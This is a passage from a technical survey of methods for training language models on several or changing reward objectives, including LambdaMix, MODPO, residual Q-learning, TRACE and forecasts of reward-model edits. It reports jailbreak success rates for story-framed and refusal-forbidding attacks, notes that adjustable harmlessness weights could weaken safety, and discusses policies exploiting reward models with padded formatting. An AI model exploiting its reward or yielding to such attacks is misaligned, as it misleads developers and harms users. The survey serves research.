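| Only the adapter mixture varies in training | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
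| Only the reward weights vary in training | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When only the reward weights vary, a single mixture generates all the training answers, so it is trained on conflicting objectives and learns a compromise between them. When only the mixture varies, every mixture learns the same objective. In both cases, changing w after training has little effect.

LambdaMix also beat separately trained models. With equal weights, it scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, compared with 5.04 and 7.75 for the better of the two kinds of separate model. A shared model can't beat a separate model that has been perfectly trained for the objective being measured, so the separate models had probably not reached their optimum. LambdaMix also had two adapters, while each separate model had one, and the raw scores leave out the KL penalty.

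The single run used 32,000 generated answers, the same number as one separate model, while five separate models needed 160,000. On this evidence, a run that covers many weightings need not require more generated answers than an ordinary one. But with one base model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that chooses among separately trained adapters and a merged version of them had a higher hypervolume than the single run on both tasks tested.

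LambdaMix's weights also don't correspond exactly to weights on the original rewards, because the standardisation differs between groups of answers. A developer who wants correctness to count four times as much as brevity would have to check which setting produces that balance.

### MODPO trains one model per weighting

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO to several rewards, but their method, MODPO, fixes the weights before training. Suppose that a developer has preference pairs for r₁ and a reward model for r₂. The policy's implicit reward r̂ should equal w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r₁ and substituting it into the usual preference loss gives

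−log σ( [ r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − w₂·(r₂(y_w) − r₂(y_l)) ] / w₁ )

In the three-answer example, B is preferred to A in 73% of the labels that follow r1, but A's reward under r2 is 2 higher than B's. With equal weights, MODPO's loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 0.5 higher than B's, which matches the mixed reward (1, 0.5, 1). MODPO therefore avoids the distortion caused by pooling two sets of labels.

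Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or beat RLHF with several rewards while using a third of the computation. The developer can reuse the reward model for r₂ at every weighting, so each new weighting requires roughly one more DPO run. At the earlier figure of $38 per run for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60,000 pairs, ten weightings would cost about $380. This is affordable for a product with a few fixed settings, but it doesn't let every user choose their own weights.

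### A layer that adjusts the strength of training

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) train a model for one objective but let users set the objective's strength later. They copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy before the original layers, and set its output projections to zero so that it initially changes nothing. Training updates only this added layer.

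During generation, the model processes the text both with and without the added layer. The program combines the two sets of logits using DeRa's formula, so λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 gives the trained one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after DPO. MT-Bench is a chat test scored out of 10, and its second turn asks a follow-up question.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench, second turn |
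|---|---|---|
| Before DPO (λ = 0) | 5.4% | 7.01 |
| Added layer, λ = 0.5 | 14.2% | 7.53 |
| Added layer, λ = 1 | 25.7% | 6.70 |
| Added layer, λ = 2 | 31.0% | 5.58 |
| DPO on all parameters | 25.2% | 7.80 |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 36.5% | 8.28 |

The added layer took 50 minutes to train, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for all the parameters. At λ = 1, it did about as well as full DPO on AlpacaEval, but its follow-up answers got worse as λ rose. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained only single exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO used the same data and improved the score for follow-up answers. The added layer also improved that score with Llama-3.1-8B.

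The method doubles the memory used by the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Both paths also run through all the original layers after the first, so generation takes almost as many operations as DeRa. The method's main advantages are that it takes less time to train and doesn't require storing a second full model.

The same design can adjust how long a model reasons. After the added layer was trained on short mathematics solutions, raising λ shortened the model's reasoning. Setting λ below zero made a 7-billion-parameter model reason for longer and raised its average accuracy on three mathematics tests by nearly 4%.

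### Weightings and rewards outside the training set

He and colleagues tested MOC on four random sets of weights that it hadn't seen in training. Its rewards still followed the weights, and it beat RiC in most cases. The team acknowledges that the test required only interpolation, because training had covered both extremes and every step of 0.1 between them.

A policy trained on mixtures of known rewards can fail on a reward that wasn't part of training. In the three-answer example, PoEM matched the reward (0, 1, 0) exactly by giving both experts negative weights. Even a policy that has learned the exact optimum for every mixture of r1 and r2 gives B a probability of at most 29% at any setting, while the optimum for the new reward gives it 54%. A model trained only on positive weights hasn't learned how to respond to negative ones.

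Replacing one of the reward models causes a similar problem. Every weighting that includes the old reward model becomes outdated, so the developer has to retrain the shared model. Until then, the developer can use best-of-N with the new reward model to choose among answers generated under several weightings, which vary more than answers from a single fixed policy.

### Describing the objective with examples or rules

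A model's input can also describe preferences outside any fixed list of rewards. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) extends DPO to a policy that takes a few of a user's preference pairs as input. A second network converts the pairs into numbers that modify the language model's parameters. During training, some of each user's pairs are the input and others are the target, so the model learns to infer preferences from examples. A new user then supplies a few comparisons instead of a weighting of rewards.

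A written policy can cover an even wider range of objectives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content according to a policy the operator supplies. When the rules change, the operator edits the text. However, the model only classifies content, so a new policy doesn't change how a separate assistant writes. The operator could use the classifications to block answers, choose among several samples or provide a reward for further training.

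A new policy may depend on distinctions that training didn't cover, so operators need their own labelled cases to measure how accurately the model applies it. A model that writes answers can also stop following instructions, as happened in *REAR*'s tests when unrelated exchanges came before the question.

### When the input conflicts with trained habits

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the same reference model at every weighting, so the reference model's behaviors can persist even when the user gives them no weight. Karouzos and Aletras prompted their Qwen3.5-9B model about manipulative marketing techniques. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With all the weight on helpfulness, it explained how an inflated original price makes a discount look better, but added an ethical caveat. That answer scored 7.8 for harmlessness, while the answer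 at equal weights scored 5.8.

This was a single prompt. Averaged over the test set, harmlessness never fell when its weight increased, and helpfulness fell in only one of the ten steps between settings. The averages therefore show the control's effect better than any one answer does, though users see individual answers.

The control can also weaken safety training. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could reduce the weight on harmlessness, and Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful reward scores in the prompt. Developers who offer these settings have to test them as well as the default. Testing eleven weightings would take about 400 to 480 H100-hours, based on the earlier figure of 36 to 44 for one model on four tasks. This would cost $800 to $970, more than many of the DPO runs that the shared model replaces.

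## Where should retraining start from, and what can it reuse?

When a shared model hasn't learned the new reward and steering would cost too much, the developer has to update the weights. This requires choosing which weights to start training from and which reference model to use for the KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF uses the supervised fine-tuned model for both. The choice of reference model changes the optimum, while the starting weights affect only how quickly and how closely training approaches it.

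### Using the old policy as the reference

Suppose that a developer loads the current model as both starting point and reference, then trains on a new reward. Let π_old be the current model and π_ref the original reference. The log-ratio to the old policy splits into two parts:

log[π(y)/π_old(y)] = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π_old(y)/π_ref(y)]

The last logarithm times β is the old policy's implicit reward, r̂_old. Averaging over the new policy's responses gives

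E[r_new] − β·KL(π ‖ π_old) = E[r_new + r̂_old] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Penalising distance from the old policy is therefore the same as adding the old policy's implicit reward, r̂_old, to the new reward. This holds even if the old training stopped early, because r̂_old describes what the policy actually learned.

In the three-answer example with β = 1, suppose that r2 = (2, 0, 0) replaces r1 = (0, 1, 2).

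| Reward in the new run | KL reference | Optimum for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| r2 | Original reference | 0.881, 0.072, 0.048 |
| r2 | Optimum for r1 | 0.617, 0.136, 0.247 |
| r2 − r1 | Optimum for r1 | 0.881, 0.072, 0.048 |

The middle row is the optimum for r1 + r2. It gives C a probability of 25% instead of 5%, even though C's new reward is zero.

Lowering the KL coefficient reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the old run used β_old and the new one uses β_new, the old reward has a weight of β_new/β_old. With β_new = 0.5, A's probability rises to 92%, but C is still 1.8 times as likely as B. The new reward scores B and C equally and the original reference favoured B, so this preference comes entirely from the old reward.

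DPO has the same problem, because its implicit rewards also measure distance from the reference. The effect builds up over repeated updates. If a company trained on a new reward every quarter, using the previous release as the reference each time, it would be optimizing the sum of five rewards after a year.

The simplest correction is to start from the old weights but keep the original reference. If the original reference is no longer available, the developer can subtract the old reward from the new one, as in the table's last row. If the KL coefficient has changed, the amount to subtract is r1 times β_new/β_old. Subtraction is accurate only if the old training reached its optimum. If the old policy had learned only half of r1, subtracting all of it would overcorrect and leave C with 1.9% instead of 4.8%.

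### Adding to an unknown reward

Sometimes the developer wants to optimise a sum of the old and new rewards. For example, someone who downloads a chat model may want to keep its behaviour and add one rule, without knowing what reward its makers used. Li, Tang and colleagues call this kind of problem policy customization in *Residual Q-Learning*. The aim is to start with a policy that is optimal for an unknown reward r_old and find the optimal policy for ω·r_old + r_add, where r_add is the new reward and ω sets how much the old reward counts.

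Their method comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. A Q-function gives the expected future reward of taking action a in state s, and the optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the weight on variety. The residual Q-function, Q_R, is the new total's Q-function minus ω times the old one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give an equation for it that is equivalent to

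Q_R(s,a) = r_add(s,a) + γ·E[ α·log Σ_a′ π_old(a′|s′)^ω · exp(Q_R(s′,a′)/α) ]

where s′ is the next state, a′ an action available there and γ a discount on later rewards. The customised policy is then proportional to π_old(a|s)^ω · exp(Q_R(s,a)/α). The equation contains the old policy's probabilities but not its reward, so the developer never has to recover that reward.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that when ω = 1, this is the same as training with the old policy as the KL reference and α as the KL coefficient. For text with a single reward at the end, Q_R is also the value function used in token-level steering, except that the old policy replaces the reference model.

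Other values of ω need care in language models because the power applies to the whole old policy, including the part inherited from the original reference. In the example, ω = 0.5 gives (0.711, 0.123, 0.166), but the optimum for half of r1 plus all of r2 is (0.781, 0.105, 0.115). With real text, a low ω would also make the model less likely to produce fluent sentences. A developer who has the original reference can avoid both problems by using DeRa's mixture, π_ref^(1−ω) · π_old^ω, as the new reference.

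Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can solve the same problem without a residual Q-function. The program adds ω·α·log π_old(a|s) to the new reward at each step, along with the usual entropy bonus. Researchers have tested this approach on simulated robots, where policy gradients tend to do better than Q-learning if many simulations run in parallel.

The published demonstrations mostly involve simple control tasks. In one, Li and colleagues took policies for parking a car in a target slot and added a penalty for touching the slot's boundaries. A policy trained by reinforcement learning changed its whole path to avoid the boundaries. Another policy, trained by imitating demonstrations, had failed to stop inside the slot, but after customisation it did, because the boundary penalty guided it.

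Pronovost and colleagues used the method to learn from emergency stops. In a simulated landing task, a supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Training only to avoid stops produced a craft that stayed away from the ground. Adding the stop signal to an existing policy's implicit reward produced one that landed, because the existing policy contained information about the task that the stops did not. For the same reason, it makes sense to preserve a chat model's unknown reward when adding a narrow rule.

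*Q-Adapter* (Li and colleagues, 2025) applies residual Q-learning to language models. The developer trains an added module on preference data for the new objective and combines it with the original model to form the customised policy. In tests with Llama 3.1 on domain-specific preferences and on helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method learned the new preferences and kept existing knowledge better than the alternatives did. The method also keeps the original model's faults, because the developer can't choose which parts of an unknown reward to preserve.

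### Choosing the starting weights

Any policy falls short of the best objective value by β times its divergence from the optimum, so the old policy is a good starting point only if the new optimum is close to it. If a new reward model lowers C's score from 2 to 1.5, the r1 optimum starts 0.03 below the best value and the original reference 0.19 below. If r2 replaces r1 instead, the r1 optimum starts 1.40 below and the reference 0.43 below.

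Developers can estimate this before training. They sample responses from each candidate, score each response with the new reward, subtract β times its log-ratio to the original reference, and compare the candidates' averages. At the generation speed given earlier, sampling 16 responses to each of 500 prompts would cost about $7 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, give a theoretical reason to compare policies this way. They study a developer who has several existing reward models of unknown quality and wants to satisfy human preferences with as few new labels as possible. One of these models might come from another language or score a summary by its similarity to an expert's. An old policy also counts as a reward model, through its implicit reward.

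New labels are most informative when they cover responses that the best policy would write. The team measures this with a coverage coefficient:

Cov = average of π\*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π\*

The coefficient is 1 when the two policies match and grows when π rarely writes what π\* would. (PoEM's coverage score is a different quantity.) If rewards lie between 0 and R, and no policy's log-ratio to the reference exceeds R/β in size, then

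Cov ≤ 1 + κ·[J(π\*) − J(π)]/β, with κ = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x) and x = e^(2R/β)

A policy with a high objective value must therefore cover the optimum reasonably well. For r2, the coefficient is 1.6 for the original reference and 4.4 for the r1 optimum, and the corresponding bounds are 26 and 82. The bounds are far too high, but they put the two policies in the right order. They get much looser as the penalty weakens. When R/β is 10, κ is about 485 million, which makes the bound useless.

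The link disappears without a KL penalty. If one answer earns the highest reward and several others earn slightly less, a policy that always gives the same second-best answer earns nearly the maximum reward but never gives the best answer. With the penalty, this policy is far from optimal.

Huang, Li and colleagues use this result to build an algorithm called transfer policy optimization (TPO). TPO repeatedly estimates how far each existing policy falls short under the new human preferences and uses the best one to write responses for people to compare. It also trains a policy with an offline method on all the labels collected so far and adds it to the candidates. The old reward models influence which responses people see, but only the new labels determine the objective. By contrast, when an old policy serves as the KL reference, its old reward remains part of the objective.

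The guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall over T rounds. If one of the existing reward models is good, regret is low early on. After a finite time, it grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The long-run rate doesn't depend on the usual measures of how hard exploration is, but the constants still include factors exponential in R and R/β.

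Estimating objective values repeatedly takes a lot of compute for a language model, so the practical version compares win rates against the policy being trained. It works with DPO, IPO and other methods that don't train a reward model. The team tested it by fine-tuning T5, an older family of text models, to write summaries, and reports that transfer made training more effective. This narrow test offers little evidence about a large assistant whose safety rules have changed.

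### When the best answers become too rare

A policy can only learn from answers it generates. If the old objective made an answer rare and the new one favours it, training from the old policy may start slowly. Answer A is the best under r2, but the r1 optimum needs 5.6 samples on average to produce it, compared with 2 for the original reference. In real training, the gap can be much larger. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, a batch with no correct answers provides no learning signal.

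Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that training can also make the best answers rarer. They study REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. When a policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer, one exact update changes the score of answer y in proportion to

π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain more than a rare answer that is much better. Suppose an old policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and their new rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. B's score initially rises more than four times as fast as C's. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, the average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.89 while C's probability falls from 10% to about 6%. C's probability starts to rise again only after A's has fallen almost to zero.

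In the team's worst case, the fall is much larger. The starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but before training brings the reward within ε of its maximum, that answer becomes so rare that the number of samples needed to find it is exponential in 1/√ε. Reducing ε to a quarter roughly squares the number of samples, and training time grows in proportion to that number.

More samples wouldn't help, because the proof already uses exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse either. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak only pulls the best answer's probability back up once that answer is extremely rare. This is consistent with the coverage bound above, which also becomes useless when the penalty is weak.

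The proof shows that coverage collapse is possible. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect it to persist in more complex settings because their example is so simple. But the example uses plain REINFORCE with a constructed reward, so it doesn't establish how often PPO has the problem in practice.

Their remedy is to reset the reference policy during training. A strong KL penalty keeps the policy in each stage close to a reference that still writes good answers. After a fixed number of steps, the current policy becomes the new reference and the next stage begins. In a small simulation with a reset every 100 steps, the best answer kept becoming more likely, and training avoided the long plateau that slowed REINFORCE. They also prove that, for versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets, the number of samples and updates needed depends on how often the base model writes the best answers. The proof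 covers training a final layer on top of fixed features, not a full network.

Resets weaken the overall KL penalty, as OCRM's moving reference does. This is no drawback for Huang, Jiang and colleagues, who judge policies by reward alone. A developer who wants the original KL-regularised optimum can keep the usual penalty towards the original reference and add a second penalty towards the most recent policy. The second penalty slows each stage, but it falls to zero once the policy stops changing, so the final target is unchanged.

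### Updating the reference during DPO and IPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during offline training. They call these "trust region" versions of DPO and IPO, after optimisation methods that limit each step to a region around the current solution. A hard update copies the current policy into the reference every fixed number of steps. A soft update happens at every step and sets the reference's parameters to

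α · current policy + (1 − α) · previous reference

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1.

The team wanted to counter DPO's tendency to make both responses in a pair less likely. The loss flattens as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and the team suggests that this makes the decline hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference resets every implicit reward to zero and restores the curvature. The team ran a toy problem 100 times with different seeds. Ordinary DPO shifted some probability to responses outside the data, and both kinds of update reduced this shift.

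They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on UltraFeedback, after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives its win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a test of harder user requests.

| Reference | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | IPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | IPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.2 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Soft updates | 27.3 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 19.4 |
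| Hard updates | 27.7 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 21.1 |

When the team compared models at the same KL divergence from the original model, the versions with a moving reference were still rated higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. This suggests that a weaker KL penalty doesn't explain the gains.

Updating the reference model too often made results worse. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with updates every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 42%. With updates every 64 steps, it won 30% and lost 60%. IPO's finite target margin offers less protection here, because each update resets the margin to zero and the loss then pushes it toward the full target again.

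These experiments kept the same preference labels. When the labels have changed and training starts from the old policy, updating the reference can bring the old objective back. With soft updates at α = 0.6, the original reference's weight in the updated one falls to about 1% after five steps. The new labels have hardly changed the policy by then, so the reference is close to the old policy. Later updates add the new objective, which dilutes the old one but doesn't remove it. A developer who wants to replace the old objective should therefore delay the first update until the policy no longer shows the old preferences, or leave the reference fixed.

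### Sorting old preference pairs

When a developer changes its rules, many old preference pairs usually remain valid. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the growing difference between a model's fixed behaviour and its developer's changing rules the alignment–reality gap. Their method, TRACE, sorts the old pairs under the new rules and trains the existing model differently on each group. In their code release, *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o checks whether each response complies with the new rules.

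| Preferred response | Rejected response | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the new rules | Complies | Invert the preference |
| Violates | Violates | Punish both responses |
| Complies | Either | Retain |

The punish category is for pairs in which both responses break the new rules. If a new rule forbids discussing homeopathic remedies and both responses recommend one, flipping the label would teach the model to prefer the other violation. When both responses comply, the new rules give no reason to prefer either, and Sharma and colleagues keep the pair to stabilise training.

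Let ℓ(y) be a response's log-ratio to the old policy, which is both the starting point and the reference. The losses for the three groups are

- Invert: −log σ( β·[ℓ(y_l) − ℓ(y_w)] )
- Punish: −log σ( −β·ℓ(y_w) ) − log σ( −β·ℓ(y_l) )
- Retain: KL(π_old ‖ π) on the preferred response

where y_w and y_l are the old winner and loser. The invert loss is DPO with the labels reversed, although the paper's abstract gives IPO as its example. The punish loss makes both responses less likely without indicating what should replace them. As an option, a stronger model can write a compliant answer, which then becomes the winner in a DPO pair.

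TRACE also gives each conflicting pair a weight. It builds a small batch of pairs that follow the new rules and calculates the direction in which they would move the model's parameters. A pair gets a larger weight if its own gradient points the same way, and a weight of zero if it points the opposite way. For punished pairs, Sen Sharma and colleagues' published algorithm fills this batch with compliant responses drawn at random from the whole dataset. Some of these responses answer other prompts, so an irrelevant answer can count as the better one.

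Using the old policy as the reference works well for retained pairs but weakens the correction on inverted ones. If the old policy prefers the old winner by an implicit reward gap of 2, DPO's step factor starts at 0.5, instead of 0.88 with the original reference.

The team tested TRACE on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One dataset was a 20,000-pair sample of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The other was synthetic, and its new rules kept the bans on helping with fraud and copyright violations, replaced a ban on insults with a requirement for blunt criticism, and extended the limits on medical advice. They compared TRACE with full DPO retraining on relabelled pairs and with U2A, a method that suppresses unwanted responses.

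| Measure | Full DPO retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the new rules | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| The same, with 20% of labels flipped | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| Successful attacks using a fictional story | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Successful attacks forbidding refusals | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| HellaSwag, a common-sense test | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

TRACE came close to full retraining on ordinary prompts, but harmful requests presented as part of a story succeeded more than twice as often as they did against the fully retrained model. Human annotators preferred the fully retrained model's answers to TRACE's in 68.2% of comparisons on the safety data and 74.6% on the synthetic data. These figures don't support the project page's claim that TRACE closes 81.8% of the gap to full retraining; 81.8% is TRACE's win rate against U2A.

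Sharma and colleagues describe the human test inconsistently. They say they updated models trained on the new rules back towards the old ones, but that annotators judged the answers by the new rules. The preference percentages are therefore less reliable than the automatic measurements.

The code labels the retrained baseline's data with the same GPT-4o judgements that TRACE uses for sorting, so the baseline also doesn't test human relabelling. Neither method needs new human labels, and GPT-4o's mistakes affect both. On this evidence, a developer with a capable judge model would do better to relabel the old pairs and run DPO in full. At the earlier rate of $38 for 60,000 pairs, the run would cost about $13 for 20,000.

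But the result may depend on how carefully the developer handles the relabelled pairs. In another test with Llama-3.1-8B and 20,000 pairs, a model trained with plain DPO on GPT-4o's labels followed the new rules only 52.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for one trained with TRACE. TRACE's figure fell to 58.1% without the sorting step and to 62.8% with equal weights. Removing the KL term for retained pairs raised the figure slightly, from 70.7% to 71.5%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.2 to 64.1.

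## How do models respond when training continues under a changed objective?

Developers often edit a reward model to fix one fault, such as answers padded with headings and bullet points, but they don't know whether the edit worked until they train on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome beforehand in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. Their method needs only samples from the current policy, scored by the old and new reward models, whereas PoEM also needs a set of trained experts to preview a new reward.

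### A forecast from covariance

Suppose that the current policy π is optimal for the old reward, and an edit changes the reward of each answer by Δr(y). With the same β and reference, the new optimum is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(Δr(y)/β)

For a small edit, the exponential is close to 1 + Δr(y)/β. Scaling the probabilities to add up to one then gives

π_new(y) ≈ π(y) · [1 + (Δr(y) − E[Δr])/β]

Let f(y) be anything measurable about an answer, such as its number of headings. Multiplying both sides by f(y) and adding up over all answers gives the predicted change in its average:

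E_new[f] − E[f] ≈ Cov(f, Δr)/β

The covariance is positive if answers with more headings tend to gain more from the edit than other answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues calculate it separately for each prompt and then average the results, because adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the optimum.

In the three-answer example, let f be 1 for answer C and 0 otherwise. If an edit lowers C's reward from 2 to 1.5 at β = 1, the formula predicts that C's probability falls from 52.9% to 40.4%, compared with an exact value of 40.5%. For a large edit, such as replacing r1 with r2, the formula predicts a slightly negative probability for C, while the true optimum gives it 4.8%.

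The forecast also applies before the policy reaches its optimum. A small training step with step size η multiplies each answer's probability by roughly exp(η·r(y)), which changes the average of f by η·Cov(f, r). Changing the reward by Δr therefore changes the step's effect by η·Cov(f, Δr). Early in training, the predicted direction is the same as at the optimum, but the multiplier is about η times the number of steps instead of 1/β.

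### Fifty-four runs with forecasts fixed in advance

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They started from six copies trained with RLOO for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. They also built eight edited reward models, which raised or lowered, in different combinations, the scores for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. As a control, they retrained a ninth reward model in the same way but without the edits.

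The team trained each policy for 200 more steps under each of the nine reward models, making 54 runs at β = 0.005. Before the runs, it sampled 3,200 answers from each starting policy, 16 for each of 200 prompts, and wrote down its forecasts. By comparison, a single run generates 102,400 answers.

Under two of the edits, answers grew until 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit, and the team excluded both edits from the main analysis under a rule it had set beforehand. For the other six, the covariance explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length, measured in units of the normal spread among answers to a prompt. It also predicted the direction of change correctly in all 20 cases where the forecast had the same sign for every starting policy. Including the two excluded edits would have raised the 82% to 83%.

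The team fitted one multiplier for each feature after the runs, so the 82% mostly measures whether the predicted pattern of changes was right. In a stricter test, the team kept those multipliers and replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 preference pairs, with three better ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000. The forecast explained 66% of the change across three starting policies and 74% across all six. The largest error came with a Llama-based reward model, under which the policy added more than three times as many headings as predicted.

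The team also tried a more obvious way to predict the policy's response, by deleting one feature at a time from existing answers and measuring the change in score. This did worse, explaining only 50% of the change in the main experiment, mainly because it missed the effect on length. A reward model edited to favour headings also gave higher scores to the longer answers that contained them, so the policy learned to write longer answers. The covariance includes this effect even if no one anticipates it.

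### Early rankings can reverse

Developers care more about whether the new reward model is harder to exploit than about the number of headings. Wang and colleagues measured exploitation as the gap between an answer's score from the original reward model and its score from two stronger ones. They replaced f in the formula with this gap and ranked the six edits by how much each should change the gap.

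Over steps 20–30, the predicted and observed rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. By steps 160–200, it had fallen to −0.77. A short pilot run would have been just as misleading, because the observed rankings at steps 25 and 200 also had a correlation of −0.77. The reversal also occurred with GRPO.

The three reward-model upgrades kept their predicted order to the end, and the gap shrank under all of them. Ranking three upgrades is easier than ranking six edits. The upgrades' covariances with the gap were also more than three times as large as those of any of the six edits, so later drift may have obscured their effects less.

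The gap is also an incomplete measure of success, because a change to the reward can reduce exploitation without making the answers much better. For 13 changes that the group had tested in earlier work, the formula ranked their effects on the gap with a correlation of 0.97 after 100 steps, but the correlation for the stronger reward models' own scores was only 0.40.

The late reversal seems to depend on how far the policy moves. Edits that lowered the score for headings produced the largest KL divergences, and headings then fell by two to three times the predicted amount. In a follow-up experiment, the team recalculated the covariance after 400 steps of training against formatting. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 but reversed at β = 0.005. The team can't yet explain the reversal. A developer can repeat the calculation at a checkpoint, but can't tell from the original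 forecast that the incentive will change.

### Training stops short of the KL-regularised optimum

The formula also predicts how a policy's response should depend on β. If training moves steadily towards the optimum, the change in a feature after t steps should be about

Cov(f, Δr) · (1 − e^(−ηβt)) / β

Early on, the change is close to η·t·Cov(f, Δr), so β has little effect. The eventual change should be proportional to 1/β. Wang and colleagues raised the scores for headings and list markers and trained for 400 steps at three values of β. The table compares each result with a control run at the same β.

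| KL coefficient β | Initial change per step | Eventual extra formatting marks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.122 | 6.0 |
| 0.0025 | 0.150 | 7.4 |

The initial speed was roughly constant across values of β, as predicted. But cutting β to a quarter increased the eventual change only 1.9 times, instead of the predicted four. On a log-log plot of the eventual change against β, the slope was −0.46 instead of −1.

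Part of this shortfall could come from the approximation. If the r1 optimum in the three-answer example is the reference and C's reward rises by 1, cutting β from 1 to 0.25 only doubles the exact rise in C's probability, from 22 to 45 percentage points, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Wang and colleagues reply that formatting had no such ceiling in their runs, where it was still increasing at the lowest β.

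The follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it included a larger β, at which the approximation should be more accurate. With β = 0.02, raising the score for formatting produced only about a quarter of the change that the optimum implies, while lowering it by the same amount produced about 90%. Training can therefore stop well short of the optimum, but how far short depends on the edit.

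For increases in the score, the results fit training as if the KL coefficient were β + β₀. The team estimated β₀ at 0.0065 in the first experiment and 0.0029 in the follow-up. It suggests that limited step sizes or PPO-style clipping could cause this extra pull towards the reference, but hasn't tested either explanation.

The shortfall matters for methods that combine trained models, because they treat each log-ratio as the full reward divided by β. Suppose β₀ is 0.0065 for the whole policy. A model trained at β = 0.005 would then behave like the optimum for 0.0115, and one trained at 0.0025 like the optimum for 0.009. To approximate the second model from the first, DeRa would use λ = 2, but λ = 1.28 would match it. Reaching the true optimum for β = 0.0025 would take λ = 4.6. A developer using DeRa to choose a setting for a later run would therefore expect a larger change than the run would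 produce.

DeRa closely predicted separately trained models in its own tests, but its summariser was trained at β = 0.1, where adding 0.0065 to β would make little difference. Combining policies for different rewards is safer if they all fall short by the same proportion, because the balance between the rewards stays right and only their overall strength is too low. If one policy learned most of its reward and another only a quarter, the balance is wrong too. Developers can correct for this by choosing the weights based on the combined model's measured behaviour instead of the nominal values of β.

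### Training on one preference after another

With DPO, a developer changes the objective by continuing training on new preference pairs. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, using LoRA. They chose two objectives from each of four datasets and trained on them one after the other, in both orders. The second stage used the model from the first stage as both its starting point and its reference model.

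The table shows the share of held-out pairs for which training shifted the model towards the preferred response, relative to the original Llama model. A score of 50% means no overall shift. The last column comes from the runs that started with the second objective.

| Dataset and order | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, trained alone |
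|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| HelpSteer2, verbose then coherent | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 | 66.0 |
| HelpSteer2, coherent then verbose | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 86.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
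| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 82.4 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 | 85.1 |

The first preference weakened in five of the eight orders but never disappeared, and it grew slightly stronger in the other three. In UltraFeedback, the two objectives mostly reward the same answers, and training on either one alone already raised the other above 80%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness had a very strong training signal, and later training on helpfulness didn't reduce harmlessness.

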